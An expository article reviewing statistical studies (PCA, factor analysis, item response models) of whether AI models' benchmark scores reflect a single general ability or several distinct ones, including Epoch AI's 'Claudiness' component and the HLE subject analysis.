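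Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the release-date trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the trend was removed, but that figure appears to be the average for a different set of eight benchmarks, and other results in the paper imply about 0.87 for these five. Release date therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but far from all.

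Removing the effect of model size gives a similar picture. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models' results on a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

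When models' percentage scores in two subjects have a correlation of 0.71, using one score to predict the other reduces the typical error by only about 30% compared with guessing the average for every model. With a correlation of 0.48, the reduction is only about 12%.

Krakauer also calculated correlations between scores on four benchmarks within shorter periods. The correlations averaged 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven models from the next six months, and 0.43 for four models released later, once reasoning models had appeared. The fall might mean that developers had begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish a trend. The best models were also by then close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, where small chance differences can decide the ranking.

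### One large component and a trace of Claude

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many correlations at once. Its first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

Suppose two exams are scored on the same scale and their scores have a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component is the sum of a model's two scores, which measures how well it does overall, and accounts for 80% of the variation. The second is the difference between the scores, which measures how much better the model does on one exam than the other, and accounts for the remaining 20%. With ten exams that all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the first component would account for 55%.

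Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applies PCA to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using only models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, with GPQA Diamond at 0.30 and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 0.25, so it is close to an average of all the benchmarks.

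Burnham then compared the components with those from random data of the same size. Only the first was clearly larger, and the second was borderline. Models score high on the second component if they do well at office work, computer use and a factory-building game but poorly at vision tasks and FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's later finding that Claude models tend to be relatively weak at mathematics matches this pattern.

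Many of the scores in this analysis are estimates. Where a model had no result on a benchmark, Burnham filled the gap using the results of the five most similar models. This could make the models look more alike than they are and hide abilities that only a few benchmarks measure.

Zhu avoided the problem by using only complete results, from 96 model configurations that Artificial Analysis had tested on the same 12 benchmarks by July 2026. A configuration is one model at one effort setting. Zhu used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that considers only the variation that benchmarks share. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variation when Zhu extracted three factors, and for 59.6% after removing the effect of release date. (Burnham's "about half" is a share of all the variation, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

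The fall of about 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per effort setting, the fall was 24 points. Removing the effect of training compute as well, for the 58 configurations where it was known, did not make the fall larger. The adjustment for date shows what the benchmarks have in common beyond newer models being better. Zhu points out that it doesn't separate true ability from an illusion, because the date trend includes real progress.

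After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and presents this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. But the arithmetic alone would produce this average. Once we subtract each model's overall level from its scores, a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25.

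MATH, a set of competition problems, still had a correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, which tests PhD-level science. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.53 with a coding test and −0.80 with GPQA Diamond. Competition mathematics therefore had more in common with PhD-level science than school mathematics did, at least for these 19 models. How closely scores on two exams correlate may depend more on how much reasoning the exams require than on their subjects.

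### One shared ability, or everything at once?

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and the only way to improve a model is to raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers improve all of these abilities, and the scores still rise together.

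The deep and contingent worlds would produce similar tables of scores but lead to different forecasts. If a developer trains a model mainly on mathematics, its chemistry should also improve in the deep world but hardly change in the contingent one. Burnham sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though training on that data might also improve performance on other tasks.

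People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the first component of their scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that this needn't come from a single general ability, because the tests might draw on overlapping sets of many small ones. The same might be true of AI benchmarks.

Suppose models have 100 independent skills, each varying equally between models, and every exam draws on a random 50 of them. Any two exams share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. With many such exams, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation, even though the skills are independent. Chemistry and mathematics exams, for example, could both require calculation and careful reading, so a model's skill at those would affect both scores.

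Kearns argues that a general factor extracted from benchmark scores largely reflects model size, because larger models do better at most things. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities and measurement error together determine scores. This approach removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods that ignore measurement error when deriving abilities from scores.

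To find out which is the case, Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task that wasn't in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general component. If they do, developers can't have produced the agreement by preparing for that task. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" ones may not be typical.

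A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take two copies of a model, give one of them extra training in mathematics, and test both in other subjects. Chemistry scores could improve just because the model calculates better, so the tests would also need to include subjects that require little calculation, such as history. Higher history scores as well would be good evidence for a broad shared ability.

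Differences in preparation can also hide a shared ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' rankings often varied substantially between related tasks, but agreed more closely once every model had trained for the task. The new study obtained similar results without a separate set of training examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, the rankings matched much better after the extra training. Some disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from differences in familiarity with a kind of question. But both sets test mathematics, so we can't assume that preparation would also bring mathematics and chemistry rankings closer together.

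### Why do studies find anywhere from one to eight abilities?

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once from models' answers to individual questions. It used the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two abilities, general reasoning and safety, without being given the purpose of each benchmark. MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning, compared with 0.81 for GPQA and 0.70 for MATH.

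The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people and models on one scale and later built a version with four abilities. Zhu also lists studies in which Ilić and Gignac found one ability, Burnell and colleagues found three, and Maimon and colleagues found eight.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | 1, with a borderline second |
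| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026 | Models and groups of people | A large, mostly empty table | 4 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The choice of benchmarks explains a lot of this. Ten of Ai2's 16 benchmarks test safety, so it isn't surprising that safety emerged as an ability. Ten chemistry benchmarks might have produced a chemistry ability instead. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other abilities. The models it studied all date from March 2025 or earlier.

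The results also depend on which models are tested. The ADeLe Team, which rates questions against fixed scales, notes that these methods can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model reads English equally well, reading won't appear as a separate ability, however many questions depend on it. An ability that all the models lack won't appear either. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure from one generation to the next, but each generation of AI models may differ in new ways, so the number of abilities these methods find can change with the models tested.

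The ADeLe Team also criticises these studies for using too narrow a range of tests, and describes Burnham's tests as mostly reasoning and mathematics. That seems a little unfair, since they also include video, computer use and office tasks. The team further argues that it is inconsistent to credit models with only one to three abilities while calling their performance "jagged", or very uneven across tasks. But the two claims can be compatible, because if one component accounts for half of the variation, the other half can still reflect strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks.

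The number of factors depends on the rule used to choose it, even with the same models and benchmarks. Zhu's main rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would usually produce, gave one. Another common criterion, which weighs better fit against extra complexity, gave four. With only 96 configurations, random data can produce fairly large factors, so the stricter rule could easily miss a real but modest second ability.

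A small ability can still improve predictions. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors also predicted better on average for the other eight benchmarks, which include GPQA Diamond and HLE. The advantage was small, and the simple average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate for the four work benchmarks. For most purposes, a model's average score is a good guide to its score on another benchmark, and a fuller profile improves the prediction slightly.

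### The model with four abilities

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added abilities because its single scale couldn't handle puzzles that are easy for people and hard for models. Its formula has this form, with a guessing floor added:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)))

Each a is one of a test-taker's four abilities, and each w is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. A strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a benchmark might have weights of 1.5 and 0.5 on two abilities, no weight on the others, and a difficulty of 2. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 gets a weighted total of 3, and so does a model with abilities of 1 and 3. Both totals are one above the difficulty, so both models score 73%, and the score doesn't distinguish their ability profiles.

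Scores on many benchmarks would help to separate such profiles, but only 6% of the cells in the lab's table contain scores, or about six per test-taker. The same scores can also support different sets of abilities. If "mathematics" and "chemistry" fit the data, their average and their difference can fit equally well, just as we can describe a place on a map by its distance north and east or north-east and north-west.

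The lab's repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities. To make them agree, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, the runs disagreed when the lab used three abilities instead of four. In the final version, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently. The final version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability, but the lab chose the number four, so it doesn't show how many abilities models have.

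The lab named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Legacy question answering depends mostly on old benchmarks that nobody has run on recent models, so it may reflect when researchers used those tests more than it reflects a distinct skill.

In this analysis, biology and research mathematics draw largely on the same ability, scientific knowledge and reasoning. The benchmarks that best define this ability include chemistry and biology questions from WMDP, the science subjects in GPQA, and FrontierMath. With so few scores, however, the method might have missed a smaller difference between biology and research mathematics.

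### Do subjects separate within a single exam?

Comparing subjects within one exam avoids some of the differences between benchmarks. For their Stanford student project, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions to a range of models. They analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions, leaving out questions that no model answered correctly.

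If models had distinct strengths in chemistry or mathematics, questions in the same subject should tend to be answered correctly by the same models. There was little sign of this. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the first three components of the questions' results, compared with the 1.6% or so that randomly assigned labels would explain. After Sharma and colleagues removed the effect of general ability, the results for two questions in the same subject were no more alike than those for two in different subjects.

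The researchers also estimated each model's ability in single subjects. Its correlation with overall ability was 0.81 for mathematics, 0.86 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.87 for both computer science and biology/medicine. These figures are somewhat too high as a measure of how well one subject predicts the others, because the overall estimate includes the subject's own questions. Biology/medicine supplies 122 of the 428 questions. Physics and chemistry had only 26 and 22 questions, too few for a useful estimate.

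Sharma and colleagues' main evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that a single general factor accounts for 99.8% of the variation that the questions share, but they calculated this from a model that allows only one ability, which almost always produces a figure close to 100% for a long exam. Even if each of the 428 questions correlated at only 0.3 with the general factor, the result would be about 98%.

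Noise could also hide differences between subjects. The models answered only about 17% of questions correctly on average, which isn't far from what guessing could achieve, and lucky guesses fall across subjects at random. HLE's makers had removed most questions that the models of 2024 could answer, including those that might have shown which subjects each model was strong in. The project also dropped eight models with too many missing answers. Many of these were reasoning models, whose subject profiles might have differed most from the rest.

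A much broader study found little separation between kinds of ability, though it didn't compare academic subjects. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as closely as benchmarks of the same kind agreed with each other. Giving each model a separate ability for each of two benchmarks, rather than one ability for both, hardly improved predictions for single questions. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so they don't come only from mixing two generations of models.

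Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They found that sharing an answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' scores about twice as strongly as being meant to test the same ability. Most of this effect came from free-text answers that another language model marked. Multiple-choice questions and short answers with a fixed key differed less clearly from each other, so answer format is less of a concern when comparing GPQA with FrontierMath than when comparing either with a benchmark of marked essays.

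Exams in the same subject can even fall into different groups. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, GPQA Diamond depended almost entirely on a factor for academic knowledge, while CritPt, which consists of research-level physics problems, depended almost entirely on one for hard reasoning. Although GPQA Diamond contains 86 physics questions, its scores were a better predictor of how well models follow complicated instructions than the physics label would suggest. This grouping is tentative because Zhu's main rule didn't support using three factors. The academic knowledge and hard reasoning factors also had a correlation of 0.72.

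The clearest exceptions to this agreement between subjects are specialised models such as InternMath, which scored far higher in mathematics than in history on MMLU-Pro. If many of the models tested were specialised like this, mathematics and history would appear as separate abilities, and a high score in one would predict the score in the other much less reliably.
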